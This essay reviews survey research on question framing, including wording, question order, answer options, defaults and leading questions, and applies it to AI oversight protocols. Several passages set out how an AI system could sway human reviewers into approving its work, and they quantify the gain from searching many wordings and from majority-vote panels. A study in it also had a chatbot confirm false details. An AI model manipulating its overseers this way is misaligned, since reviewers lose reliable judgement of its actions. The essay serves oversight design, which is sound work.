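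Frankovic describes a similar case from CBS News polls about the war in Iraq. Pollsters asked half the sample whether "the result of the war" had been worth the cost, and the other half whether "removing Saddam Hussein from power" had been. More people said yes to the second version, but it covers only one result of the war. The gap later shrank to almost nothing, although the wording had stayed the same. A developer who tested two phrases would therefore have to test them again as opinions changed, whatever the first result.

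If the rule for the allowed set is only that an AI system must keep to the subject, both "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" are permitted. A stricter rule that the wordings must be equivalent might exclude the pair, but only if somebody notices the difference in meaning. Phrases that sound interchangeable but differ slightly in meaning may have the most power to change a verdict.

### Effects that don't travel

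Schuman and Presser also tested the effect of adding two words to a question. In 1974 they asked some Americans whether a person who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion should be "allowed to speak", and asked others whether the person should be "allowed the freedom to speak". The added words raised support from 65.8% to 71.7%.

Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries (*Lack of replication or generalization?*, 2022). Unlike most psychologists, they used random samples of each population. Adding "the freedom" raised support by 2.8 points in the United States, 3.5 in Canada, 4.1 in the Netherlands, 5.8 in Taiwan, and 4.3 and 8.0 in two German samples. It had no significant effect in France, the United Kingdom, Iceland, Denmark, Sweden or Norway.

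Their explanation is that the word only helps where people prize freedom. In the eight countries with survey data on values, the effect was larger where people attached more importance to being free. Across all eleven countries, the effect averaged 3.8 points where the national anthem mentions freedom and 0.2 points in the rest. Eight or eleven countries are very few for this kind of comparison, and an anthem is a crude measure of what people value. Sweden's mentions freedom, yet the effect there was not significant, and France has "liberty" in its national motto. Support was also above 79% in every country without the word, which left little room for it to rise. The explanation is plausible, but there is stronger evidence that the same wording works in only some countries.

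However, countries ranked in nearly the same order under both wordings, with a correlation of 0.90 in their willingness to permit the speech. Using the same wording for every summary can likewise preserve their ranking by pass rate.

In the disease problem, the effect of describing outcomes as lives saved rather than lives lost apparently doesn't depend on local culture, unlike the effect of loaded words like "freedom". Klein and colleagues found that the size of the effect hardly depended on whether people were in the United States or abroad, or in a laboratory or online. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Yamada, Ćepulić and colleagues (2021), in *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, gave volunteers a modified version of the problem in 47 languages and dialects. Kühberger reports that Im and Chen used these data to calculate an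 effect of 0.61 across 49 countries.

### The results on one scale

Percentage points are easy to read, but they understate changes near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to move. The table therefore also gives a standardised effect called Cohen's *h*. For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

A rise from 45% to 55% gives an *h* of 0.20, while a rise from 85% to 95% gives 0.34. Values of *h* are broadly comparable with the standardised effects above. Most of those here are calculated from the published percentages. For the Utrecht voters, the table gives the recalculated standardised effects and the shift each would produce in a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers. The points for the 49-country survey are converted from its *h* in the same way.

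| Wordings compared | People | Answers under the two wordings | Shift in points | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not allow / forbid speeches against democracy | US, 1941 | 75% / 54% | 21 | 0.44 |
| Not allow / forbid speeches for communism | US, 1976 | 56% / 39% | 17 | 0.34 |
| Not forbid / allow speeches promoting racism | New Zealand, 1989 | 31% / 13% | 18 | 0.44 |
| Not allow / forbid interracial marriage | US, 1989 | 32% / 19% | 13 | 0.30 |
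| Not allow / forbid a communist's speech | US, 1989 | 35% / 34% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Opposites such as "ban" / "allow" | Utrecht voters, 2014 | 3.08 / 3.03 out of 5 | about 2 | 0.04 |
| With / without "not" | Utrecht voters, 2014 | 3.00 / 2.98 out of 5 | about 1 | 0.02 |
| Certain option as lives saved / lost | Original experiment, 1981 | 72% / 22% | 50 | 1.05 |
| Certain option as lives saved / lost | Over 40 pooled studies | 63% / 41% | 22 | 0.44 |
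| Certain option as lives saved / lost | Mechanical Turk workers | 74% / 41% | 33 | 0.67 |
| Certain option as lives saved / lost | 49 countries, 2020 | – | about 30 | 0.61 |
| With / without "the freedom" | US, 1974 | 72% / 66% | 6 | 0.13 |
| With / without "the freedom" | US, 2013–15, first sample | 96% / 94% | 2 | 0.09 |
| With / without "the freedom" | US, 2013–15, second sample | 86% / 82% | 4 | 0.10 |
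| "Assistance to the poor" / "welfare" (meaning may differ) | US, mid-1980s | about 65% / 25% | about 40 | about 0.8 |

In percentage points, the effect of "the freedom" in the United States seems to have fallen by half or more since 1974, but in the standardised column it has fallen only from 0.13 to about 0.1. The standardised drop is smaller because support is now so high that even a small rise means persuading a good share of the people who were still opposed.

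The table overrepresents rewordings that make a large difference, because researchers publish and repeat the pairs that once produced a striking gap, and few people would write up a pair of synonyms that made no difference. CBS News, for example, has tested whether calling a candidate "Rudy" or "Rudolph" Giuliani changes poll answers, and found that it didn't. A typical rewording probably moves answers by a few points at most. Particular wordings on particular subjects can shift them by 20 points or more, and an AI system that tries many wordings would be looking for those.

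### Whether expertise and high stakes help

Education and interest in the subject seem to make people less sensitive to changes of polarity. Holleman and colleagues scored the Utrecht voters on both. Replacing a word with its opposite moved the average answer by about 0.15 scale points among those with the lowest scores, three times the overall figure, and had almost no effect among those with the highest. Similarly, in the countries where "the freedom" made a difference, Silber and colleagues found that the effect was 2.7 points smaller among highly educated people. They suggest that these people thought of free speech without being reminded.

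For the disease problem, Kühberger finds no consistent link between the size of the framing effect and a person's style of thinking, and only a weak link with skill at handling numbers. Age and personality also matter little. Some experiments have found that the effect shrinks when people have to deliberate and grows when they are under time pressure, so slowing judges down may help more than choosing more intelligent ones.

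Professional training doesn't reliably prevent this effect either. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors, among others, to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offers better long-term prospects but carries a risk of death during the operation. When the researchers gave the results as survival rates, 84% of the doctors chose surgery, compared with only 50% when they gave the same results as death rates. The shift was larger than in most experiments with the general public, even though these doctors knew what the numbers meant.

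The contrast may arise because knowledge helps people whose opinion is already settled. A voter who follows local politics already has a view on whether cars should be in the city centre, and only has to state it. But knowing a lot about medicine doesn't settle how much immediate danger is worth accepting for a better chance of living another five years. If this is right, expert judges would resist framing on questions of fact and on policies they know well, but much less on trade-offs. None of the experiments described here tested this directly.

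There is less evidence on stakes. The Utrecht voters had a real use for their answers and shifted very little, but the finer answer scale could also explain that. The pandemic made the disease problem far less abstract, and the effect was just as large. But nobody's life depended on the answers, and no participant was penalized for inconsistency.

Studies of food suggest that framing matters less as people get closer to acting. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis in which describing a food positively rather than negatively had a strong effect on what people thought of it (0.82) but almost none on what they intended to do about it (0.05). He also cites Poor and Isaac, who found that a label's effect shrinks or disappears once people have tried the product. A reviewer who reads the whole medical trial is in a similar position to someone who has tasted the beef, because both have more to go on than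 the description, while a person who approves an agent's command from a one-line summary has only that summary.

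## Order, answer options and built-in assumptions

Besides choosing the key words, a system that writes its own questions can vary their order, the answer options and the assumptions built into them. Some of these changes have shifted answers more than replacing "allow" with "forbid" did.

### What the person has just answered

In 1948, 37% of one group of Americans said that the United States should let in communist reporters to gather news for their home countries. When another group was first asked whether a communist country like Russia should let in American reporters, 73% then said that the United States should let in communist ones. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, attribute the 36-point difference to a sense of fairness, which makes it hard to refuse communist reporters after saying that American reporters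 should be let in.

In a consistency effect, the answers to two questions move closer together. Pew Research Center's *Question order* calls this assimilation and distinguishes it from contrast effects, in which the answers move further apart.

The best-known consistency effect comes from a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore, then president and vice president, were honest and trustworthy. Half the sample was asked about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first. When each man came first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore. When each came second, the figures were 57% and 60%. The gap shrank from 18 points to 3, probably because people judged the second man partly by what they had just said about the first.

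Stark and colleagues tested when question order affects answers, using random samples totalling 25,640 people in twelve countries. One of their experiments repeated a 1947 poll that asked, in separate questions, whether businesses and labor unions should be allowed to spend money to help elect or defeat candidates. They expected the order to matter only if people believe in treating rivals alike, favour one of the two groups, and don't think of fairness until the second question reminds them of it.

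The researchers could check the second condition directly by comparing the answers of people who heard each question first. One group was clearly more popular in seven countries. The table shows the percentage-point change in support when a question came second instead of first.

| Country | More popular group | Businesses | Unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unions | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Canada | Unions | +5.9 | −5.4 |
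| Netherlands | Unions | +4.2 | +1.0 |
| United Kingdom | Unions | +5.2 | −2.0 |
| Denmark | Businesses | +1.7 | +5.2 |
| Taiwan | Businesses | −1.4 | +5.2 |
| Iceland | Businesses | +4.3 | −0.1 |

The changes above 4 points are too large to be chance, but the smaller ones could be. In Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people liked the two groups about equally, the order made no significant difference. That fits the fairness explanation well, but the result in Iceland doesn't, because the more popular group gained there.

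In six of the seven countries, the less popular group gained from being asked about second, but the more popular group clearly lost only in the United States and Canada. People seem more willing to extend a permission than to withdraw one. If the same is true of people who supervise AI agents, an agent could win approval for a doubtful action by first asking about a similar one that nobody would refuse.

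The other experiment produced a contrast effect. People answered whether a pregnant woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she is married and doesn't want more children, and whether she should be able to if there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. In the original American experiment from 1979, 60.7% supported abortion for the married woman when that question came first, and 48.1% did when it followed the question about a defect. Stark and colleagues found a drop almost everywhere, from 3.4 points in Sweden to about 21 in Germany. The 5.5-point drop in one of the two American samples could be chance, and Japan had no drop. The order hardly affected support for abortion in the case of a defect.

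Researchers have two explanations. Wanting no more children may seem a weak reason after a strong one, just as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. Or people may assume that nobody asks the same thing twice, and so take the second question to be about women whose babies are healthy. When Bishop and colleagues asked people for their reasons, nobody mentioned birth defects, which is evidence against the second explanation.

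Both explanations require people to find a birth defect the stronger reason. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, support was about equal in the two cases, yet the order of the questions still affected the answers. Stark and colleagues take this as a challenge to both explanations. But between 86% and 95% of people in those countries said yes to each question. People who accept both reasons may still find one much stronger, which yes-or-no answers wouldn't show.

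Education did not reliably protect people in either experiment, unlike in the Dutch and "freedom" experiments on word choice. Countries still kept nearly the same ranking whichever question came first, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.99.

Both kinds of effect could influence the reviewer of the medical summary. Just before asking "Is this summary acceptable?", the system could ask "Is the main result correct?", which brings to mind a point in the summary's favour, or "Does it say how many patients dropped out?", which brings to mind a point against it. A December 2008 poll cited in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* suggests how much an earlier question can matter. Right after a question about President Bush's performance, 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going, compared with 78% without that question. If the system also decides which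 summaries the reviewer sees first, a mediocre one may look good after a dreadful one.

### How many answers match

Reversing the order of two yes-or-no questions can change people's answers, but the psychologists Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer found that the share of people who give the same answer to both, whether yes or no, stays the same. The table shows this for questions about Clinton and Gore, using percentages from *Quantum Theory Predicts Answers in Surveys* (2014), a news item from Michigan's State Appellate Defender Office.

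| Opinion | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 49% | 56% |
| Neither is honest | 28% | 21% |
| Same answer for both (sum of the above) | 77% | 77% |
| Different answers | 23% | 23% |

Starting with Gore adds seven points to "both" and takes seven from "neither". If A and B are the two questions, and the answers stand in the order in which people gave them, the rule is

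P(A yes, B yes) + P(A no, B no) = P(B yes, A yes) + P(B no, A no)

Wang and Busemeyer (2013) model such effects with the mathematics of quantum theory, which is useful here because the order of two steps can matter in it. They do not suppose that the brain is a quantum computer. The model represents a state of mind as an arrow. Answering a question projects the arrow onto the directions that represent the answer, much as a lamp casts a stick's shadow on a wall. The projection changes the arrow, so the person answers the next question from a slightly different state of mind. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* illustrates this with one pair of axes for Clinton and a tilted pair for Gore.

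The rule follows in a few lines. Let *P* be the projection for "yes" to the first question and *Q* the projection for "yes" to the second, so that 1 − *P* and 1 − *Q* stand for "no". The chance of two yeses depends on *PQP*, and the chance of two noes on (1 − *P*)(1 − *Q*)(1 − *P*). Since projecting twice onto the same directions is the same as projecting once, the sum simplifies:

*PQP* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *Q*)(1 − *P*) = 1 − *P* − *Q* + *PQ* + *QP*

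Swapping *P* and *Q* leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the share of matching answers can't depend on the order.

Psychological models rarely make such an exact prediction without adjustable parameters. Wang et al. tested it in 2014 on 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 people, and on two laboratory experiments, and found strong support. In *Perceptions of document relevance*, a much smaller study of how people judge whether documents are relevant, the prediction held for two search topics and failed for two others, possibly because the samples were so small.

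A much simpler explanation also produces the rule. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 475 privately trust both men, 195 trust neither, 280 trust only Gore and 50 trust only Clinton, and that 30% of those who trust only one man repeat their first answer to stay consistent. If Clinton comes first, 84 people who trust only Gore say "no" twice, and 15 who trust only Clinton say "yes" twice. That gives 490 double yeses and 279 double noes. If Gore comes first, the 84 say "yes" twice and the 15 say "no" twice, which gives 559 and 210. These invented numbers reproduce the whole table with ordinary probability, so the surveys are good evidence for the rule but weaker evidence for the quantum model. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder made the general point in 2018.

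For AI oversight, the rule means that the effect of order depends on how a protocol combines the answers. If an action goes ahead only when the judge says "yes" to both questions, a system that chose the better order would gain seven points on figures like these. But if the protocol sends a case to a second judge whenever the two answers differ, the order does not change how many cases the second judge sees.

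### The answers on offer

Most of the evidence on answer options is older than RLHF. Acquiescence is the easiest effect to demonstrate, because people end up agreeing with opposite statements. In the 1970s, Schuman and Presser asked one group of Americans whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They asked another group whether social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed. If the two groups were alike, at least 17% of people would agree with whichever statement they heard, even though the statements contradict each other. Disagreeing with both statements would be consistent for someone who blames individuals and social conditions equally.

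Krosnick and Presser later averaged ten such comparisons and found that 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because they look for reasons to accept a statement and stop once they have found one. This tendency would probably make judges more likely to say yes to "Do you agree that this summary is acceptable?", although in some experiments on word choice, people's reluctance to endorse a strong word outweighed it.

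The order of the options also affects which one people choose. People reading a list tend to consider the first option most carefully and may stop at the first one that seems good enough, while people listening to a list remember the last option best. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues studied the effect of hearing an option last, called a recency effect, and found that how interviewers pause within and between sentences helps explain why some questions are more prone to it than others.

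Ohio elections are a good way to measure order effects in written lists, because the state changes the order of candidates' names from one precinct to the next. Joanne Miller and Krosnick examined 118 Ohio races from 1992 and found that candidates gained an average of 2.5 percentage points from being listed first. The effect is small, but an AI system that asks multiple-choice questions could get this advantage every time by listing its preferred option first, and no single list would look suspicious.

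A middle option, such as "about the same", has a larger effect. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, offering one usually raised the share of people who chose it by 10 to 20 points. It drew from both sides, so the balance among everyone else changed little. If 60 of 100 reviewers would pass a summary and 40 would fail it, a middle option that attracts 15% of each group leaves 51 passes, 34 fails and 15 in between. Passes still outnumber fails by three to two, but the summary no longer meets a requirement that 55% of reviewers pass it. A system that gains from passes would therefore leave out the middle option under that rule, but would have little reason to do so if the summary only needed a simple majority of the reviewers who take a side.

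A "don't know" option usually has an even larger effect. Schuman and Presser found that offering one led roughly an extra fifth of the sample to say "don't know". Many of these people give an opinion when the option is missing. When George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which didn't exist, about a third gave an opinion. That fell to a tenth or less when the researchers first asked people whether they had thought about the matter. Leaving out "don't know" can likewise lead a reviewer to give a verdict with no basis for it, and the record will look the same as if the reviewer had checked.

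A rating scale can also influence people through its range. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a ...". Only 16% of the first group reported watching for more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% of the second. People apparently assumed that the middle of the scale was normal and placed themselves relative to it. A reviewer estimating how many faults a long report contains might likewise give a lower number if the options are "0, 1, 2, or more than 2" than if they are "fewer than 5, 5 to 10, or more than 10".

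The numbers printed on a scale can change people's answers even when the number of steps is the same. Schwarz and colleagues also asked people how successful they had been in life, on an eleven-point scale. When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a point from 0 to 5, but when it ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose one of the matching points, from −5 to 0. People seem to have read the lowest point as "no particular success" on the first scale and as "failure" on the second. Switching a quality rating from a 0 to 10 scale to a −5 to +5 scale could therefore raise the average with no change in the work.

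The last of these features is the default, the option that applies if a person does nothing. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be an organ donor. The share who became donors was 42% when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default, so nearly all of the difference came from the default against donating. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies and found that defaults had an average standardised effect of 0.68, compared with 0.44 for framing in Kühberger's pooled studies of lives saved and lost.

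People stay with a default partly to save effort and partly because they take it as a recommendation. Both reasons apply when people approve an agent's plans. A prompt that counts pressing Enter as "yes", or a message such as "I'll go ahead in ten minutes unless you object", gets approvals from people who haven't made a decision. The AI system can't change a default set by the developer's program, but it can choose the default when it writes a free-form message.

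### Questions that take something for granted

A presupposition is an assumption built into a question. "Have the authors corrected the error in the second paragraph?" presupposes that there was an error, and a reviewer who answers either "yes" or "no" appears to accept that. A reviewer can reject the presupposition only by objecting to the question, which a form with only "yes" and "no" buttons doesn't allow.

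Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, tested a milder version of this in a famous experiment on leading questions. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students described the accident and then estimated how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. Nine students got this wording, and four other groups of nine got "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into" or "contacted" instead. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

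The students could tell little about speed from the films themselves. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, one at 20 miles per hour, one at 30 and two at 40. The average estimates for these ranged only from 36.1 to 39.7, and the crash at 20 got a higher estimate than one of those at 40. The verb in the question therefore affected the estimates more than the actual speed did.

Loftus and Palmer then tested whether the verb had changed what people remembered or only their estimates of speed. They showed 150 students a film of another accident. They asked a third of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed", a third how fast they were going when they "hit", and the rest nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with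 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed. Even among students who had given similar estimates of speed, those who had read "smashed" were more likely to report glass.

The effect on speed estimates has not held up well. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, list three earlier studies that found no effect and others that found it only in certain settings or age groups. They suspected the replications had failed because those studies left out the written description, so they tested 801 people, half of whom described the accident in writing before estimating the speed. Whether or not people wrote a description, "smashed" and "hit" led to similar estimates. With another 403 people, they compared "smashed" with "contacted", which people consider far milder, and again found no overall difference.

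In these experiments, people who wrote longer descriptions were less likely to give higher estimates after "smashed". The pattern appeared twice, but the researchers found it while exploring the data, so it needs a separate test. If it is real, judges who write down what they saw before they read the system's question may be harder to lead. Holmes and colleagues used one nine-second clip and an online sample, whereas the original study used seven films. They suggest that people today have seen so many crashes on screen that one more makes little impression.

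The broken-glass result is also not clear-cut. The psychologist Rolf Zwaan, who is preparing a large replication in about 20 languages, discussed the original study with Elizabeth Loftus. He writes in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* that she recalled the students may have heard glass breaking in the film. If so, some of them may have combined a real sound with the suggestion in the question.

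The evidence that false presuppositions work is stronger. In 1975 Loftus asked some students how fast a car in a film had been going "when it passed the barn", although the film showed no barn. A week later 17% of them said they had seen one, compared with 3% of students whose question hadn't mentioned it. *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) confirmed with 1,242 people that misleading information after an event makes people remember it less accurately. *The misinformation effect*, by Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, recently repeated one of those experiments online and notes that researchers regard this effect as robust but still disagree about its cause. Changing a verb is thus a weak way to manipulate judges, at least about speed, but a false detail that a question treats as known can end up in a person's memory.

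### A chatbot that questioned witnesses

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had an AI system ask such questions. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery, which viewers could not pause. Three groups of 50 then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera outside the shop where the robbers had left their car, although the robbers had come on foot.

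The first group answered in an online form. The second answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot that the researchers called an AI police chatbot. The third group's chatbot ran on GPT-4 and also commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details, so it told people who accepted the false detail about the car that their answer was correct and that the camera had probably captured the vehicle. The fourth group answered none of these questions.

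Everyone later rated on a seven-point scale whether they had seen each detail. Any rating on the "yes" side for a false detail counted as a false memory. The table gives the share of the five false details that people in each group remembered.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

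The effect of the questions alone is the difference between the first two rows, about 11 points on the same day. Asking them through a scripted chatbot made no significant difference. The GPT-4 chatbot added about 10 points to the scripted one, but did so by making false statements. When one person doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the person later reported having seen the tattoo. Because this adds deception to framing, the 36.4% figure overstates what an AI system could achieve with questions alone.

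Within a week, the difference between the GPT-4 group and the group that answered no questions fell from about 26 points to 16, because the second group developed more false memories. But the GPT-4 group remained more confident in its false memories, and its confidence in true memories was no different from the other groups'. A developer therefore couldn't identify misled judges by looking for a general loss of confidence.

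In a related experiment a year later, a partly overlapping team (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025, *Slip Through the Chat*) gave 180 people an article, then had some read a summary of it and others discuss it with a chatbot. The misleading summary produced false memories, and the misleading chatbot produced significantly more. This supports the finding that conversation strengthens a suggestion, but it isn't a replication of the witness interviews, since the chatbot slipped in false information instead of asking a fixed list of questions. The experiment also tested only immediate memory of material that didn't matter to the participants personally, as PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* points out. No independent team appears to have repeated the witness interviews.

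Chatbots can also help witnesses. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, people who gave a first account to a carefully managed chatbot remembered more, and more accurately, in an interview a week later than people who gave no first account. The harm in the robbery experiment came from what the chatbot asked and said.

These witnesses all had to rely on memory, whereas a reviewer who has the medical summary can check whether it mentions a statistician. But someone who watches an agent work for an hour and then answers its question about whether the third change "fixed the bug" is also relying largely on memory, unless they go back to the log.

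### Which changes add a claim

A consistent person has no reason to answer a question differently when its options are reordered, so the reordered question is equivalent to the original. The same usually applies to the order of questions, unless the first question changes what people take the second to mean. That would be the case if people really did assume that the married woman's baby was healthy.

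Adding or removing a middle or "don't know" option can change a reviewer's answer without changing their view. A reviewer who is firmly undecided will say so if the form allows it, and will otherwise have to pick a side. The two versions are therefore not equivalent, even though the question is worded identically. A protocol that controls only the question's wording and lets the system choose the answer options would miss this difference.

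Scale ranges and defaults contain no claim that could be false, but people read them as hints about what is normal or advisable. In Sher and McKenzie's terms, two versions of a question that differ only in range or default may be logically equivalent but not information equivalent. As with a choice of frame, the hint is uninformative if a system picks the range or default for its effect on the verdict.

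A presupposition adds a claim to the question. Asking about the robbers' car falsely implies that there was one, and "smashed" may be too strong a description. A checker can rewrite either as a plain sentence, such as "The robbers came by car", and compare it with the video. This makes presuppositions the easiest to forbid of the changes described here. A rule that questions may contain only established facts would exclude the car and the tattoo, but it would allow the questions about Clinton and Gore in any order.

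## How much an optimiser gains by choosing among wordings

Nearly all the experiments on question framing compared a few wordings that a researcher had written in advance. An optimiser, meaning any process that tries many options and keeps the one that scores best, can test far more. If a protocol allows a system a hundred equivalent wordings, the system's advantage depends on how far the most favourable one lies from the average, which surveys comparing two wordings don't measure. A small model shows what this distance depends on, and experiments in which machines did the optimising give some idea of whether the model's numbers are realistic.

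### The best of many wordings

Suppose that each reviewer privately scores an AI system's summary and passes it if the score is above zero. The scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of θ and a standard deviation of 1. A wording adds a push *b* to every reviewer's score, which is positive if the wording favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no". The share who say "yes" is then

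P(yes) = Φ(θ + *b*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below *x*. If θ is 0, reviewers split evenly under a neutral wording. If θ is −1.28, only 10% say "yes". The push can stand for a lower cut-off, as in Holleman's account of "forbid" and "allow", or for a change in the judgement itself, since both have the same effect on the verdicts.

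Suppose that the pushes of different wordings also follow a normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of *s*. If the system uses the most favourable of *k* wordings, its expected push is *s* × *m*(*k*), where *m*(*k*) is the expected maximum of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

*m*(*k*) = ∫ *x* · *k* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*. The formula weights each value by the chance that one draw lands there and all the others fall below it. It gives about 1.54 for 10 wordings, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

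The table shows the share of "yes" verdicts when *s* is 0.2. At that value, a wording one standard deviation better than average raises the share from 50% to 58%.

| "Yes" under a neutral wording | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 22% | 26% |
| 30% | 41% | 49% | 55% |
| 50% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| 90% | 94% | 96% | 97% |

Choosing among wordings adds the most percentage points of approval when judges are divided, but it raises approvals by the largest proportion when most judges are opposed. For example, searching through 100 wordings more than doubles approvals for something that nine out of ten judges would normally refuse.

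The gain from adding more wordings diminishes quickly. Choosing among 10 wordings gives the system almost half the gain of choosing among 1,000, so a protocol that cuts the allowed set from 1,000 to 10 would still leave the system with 12 of its 24 points on an evenly split question.

In this model, the best of 100 wordings beats the average wording by 2.51*s*, which is 2.2 times the average difference in push between two wordings picked at random (1.13*s*). As a rule of thumb, if survey experiments typically find a 4-point difference between two wordings of an evenly split question, a system that could find the best of 100 would gain about 9 points over an average wording.

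### When the system has to guess

These figures assume that the system knows every wording's push, but a real system would have to predict it. If its predictions have a correlation of *r* with the true pushes, the expected gain in push is *r* × *s* × *m*(*k*), because the highest prediction partly reflects error. With *r* at 0.5, choosing the wording with the highest prediction among 100 turns an even split into 60% instead of 69%. With *r* at 0, this does no better on average than choosing at random.

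One way to make predictions is to try each wording on some judges and count the approvals. If *n* evenly split judges see each wording, chance adds a variance of about π/(2*n*) to the estimated push, so

*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + π/(2*n*))

Suppose the system can collect 1,000 verdicts on one question and *s* is again 0.2. Trying 10 wordings on 100 judges each gives an *r* of 0.85 and an expected 60% for the winner. Trying 100 wordings on 10 judges each gives an *r* of 0.45 and an expected 59%. A larger set of allowed wordings therefore does little to help a system with little data. It helps more if the system can apply what it learned from one question to the next, for example that reviewers dislike endorsing strong words.

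### Why more judges don't help

A favourable wording pushes every judge on a panel in the same direction, so adding judges doesn't cancel its effect. Asking more people is the usual remedy for unreliable verdicts, and it works when judges make independent mistakes. Many of those mistakes cancel out, which makes the majority of a large panel more reliable than any one member.

Majority voting makes the problem worse. On the evenly split question, the best of 100 wordings raises each judge's chance of saying "yes" from 50% to 69%. A majority of three independent judges then approves 77% of the time, and a majority of 101 approves more than 99.99% of the time. With a neutral wording, either panel would approve 50% of the time. A wording that raises each judge's chance only to 55% still gives the panel of 101 an 84% chance of approving. A developer would also trust the panel's verdicts more than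 one person's.

A large panel does protect against wording when judges lean clearly one way. If a neutral wording gets 10% approval and the best of 100 gets 22%, the majority of 101 judges will still almost always refuse, whereas a single judge would approve about one time in five. With *s* at 0.2 and a search through 100 wordings, the system can win over a large panel only if at least 31% of judges would have approved under a neutral wording. On close questions, however, pooling judges makes the system almost certain to succeed.

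Reporting the average verdict instead of the majority avoids the jump from 69% to certainty. But averaging over more judges only gives a more precise estimate of the 69%, not the neutral figure of 50%.

### How much wordings really vary

The gain depends on *s*, which nobody seems to have measured for a large set of equivalent wordings. Pairs of wordings give a rough estimate, because the squared difference between two random pushes averages 2*s*². In the five "forbid" and "allow" experiments cited earlier, the differences in push were 0.57, 0.43, 0.63, 0.41 and 0.03, which gives an *s* of about 0.33. This pair is known for its large gaps, so 0.33 is surely too high for ordinary rewordings. If ordinary rewordings differ by only a few percentage points, their *s* is more like 0.05 to 0.1.

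| *s* | Average gap between two wordings, in points | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 9 | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| 0.33 | 14 | 69% | 80% | 86% |

The last three columns again show how an even split changes. The value of 0.2 used so far is plausible if the allowed wordings include polarity reversals and other known triggers, but high if they are near-synonyms.

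Published effects may also be inflated. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of nudges, which are subtle changes in how a choice is presented. After a correction for publication bias, the average standardised effect was only 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. Kühberger's review found no such drop for descriptions of lives saved and lost, so the inflation isn't equally bad everywhere. An average near zero also doesn't rule out a large gain for an optimiser, since the gain depends on how much the effects vary between wordings.

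The model probably overstates the gain because it assumes that the wordings' pushes are independent. A hundred paraphrases of "Is this summary acceptable?" are likely to be variations on a handful of ideas. If the pushes of every pair of wordings have a correlation of 0.5, the gain from searching is multiplied by √0.5, and the best of 100 gets 64% instead of 69%. If the hundred wordings are really ten ideas in ten near-identical versions each, the system is effectively choosing from ten and gets 62%.

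The number of truly equivalent wordings is also limited, though combining choices multiplies it. Five separate two-way choices, such as polarity, the order of the options and a choice between two synonyms, give 32 versions. Suppose that each choice adds or subtracts the same amount and that *s* is 0.2 overall. The best combination then has a push of √5 × 0.2, which turns an even split into 67%. The system could find that combination without testing all 32 versions, by settling each choice separately. In real questions the choices may interact, which would make the search harder.

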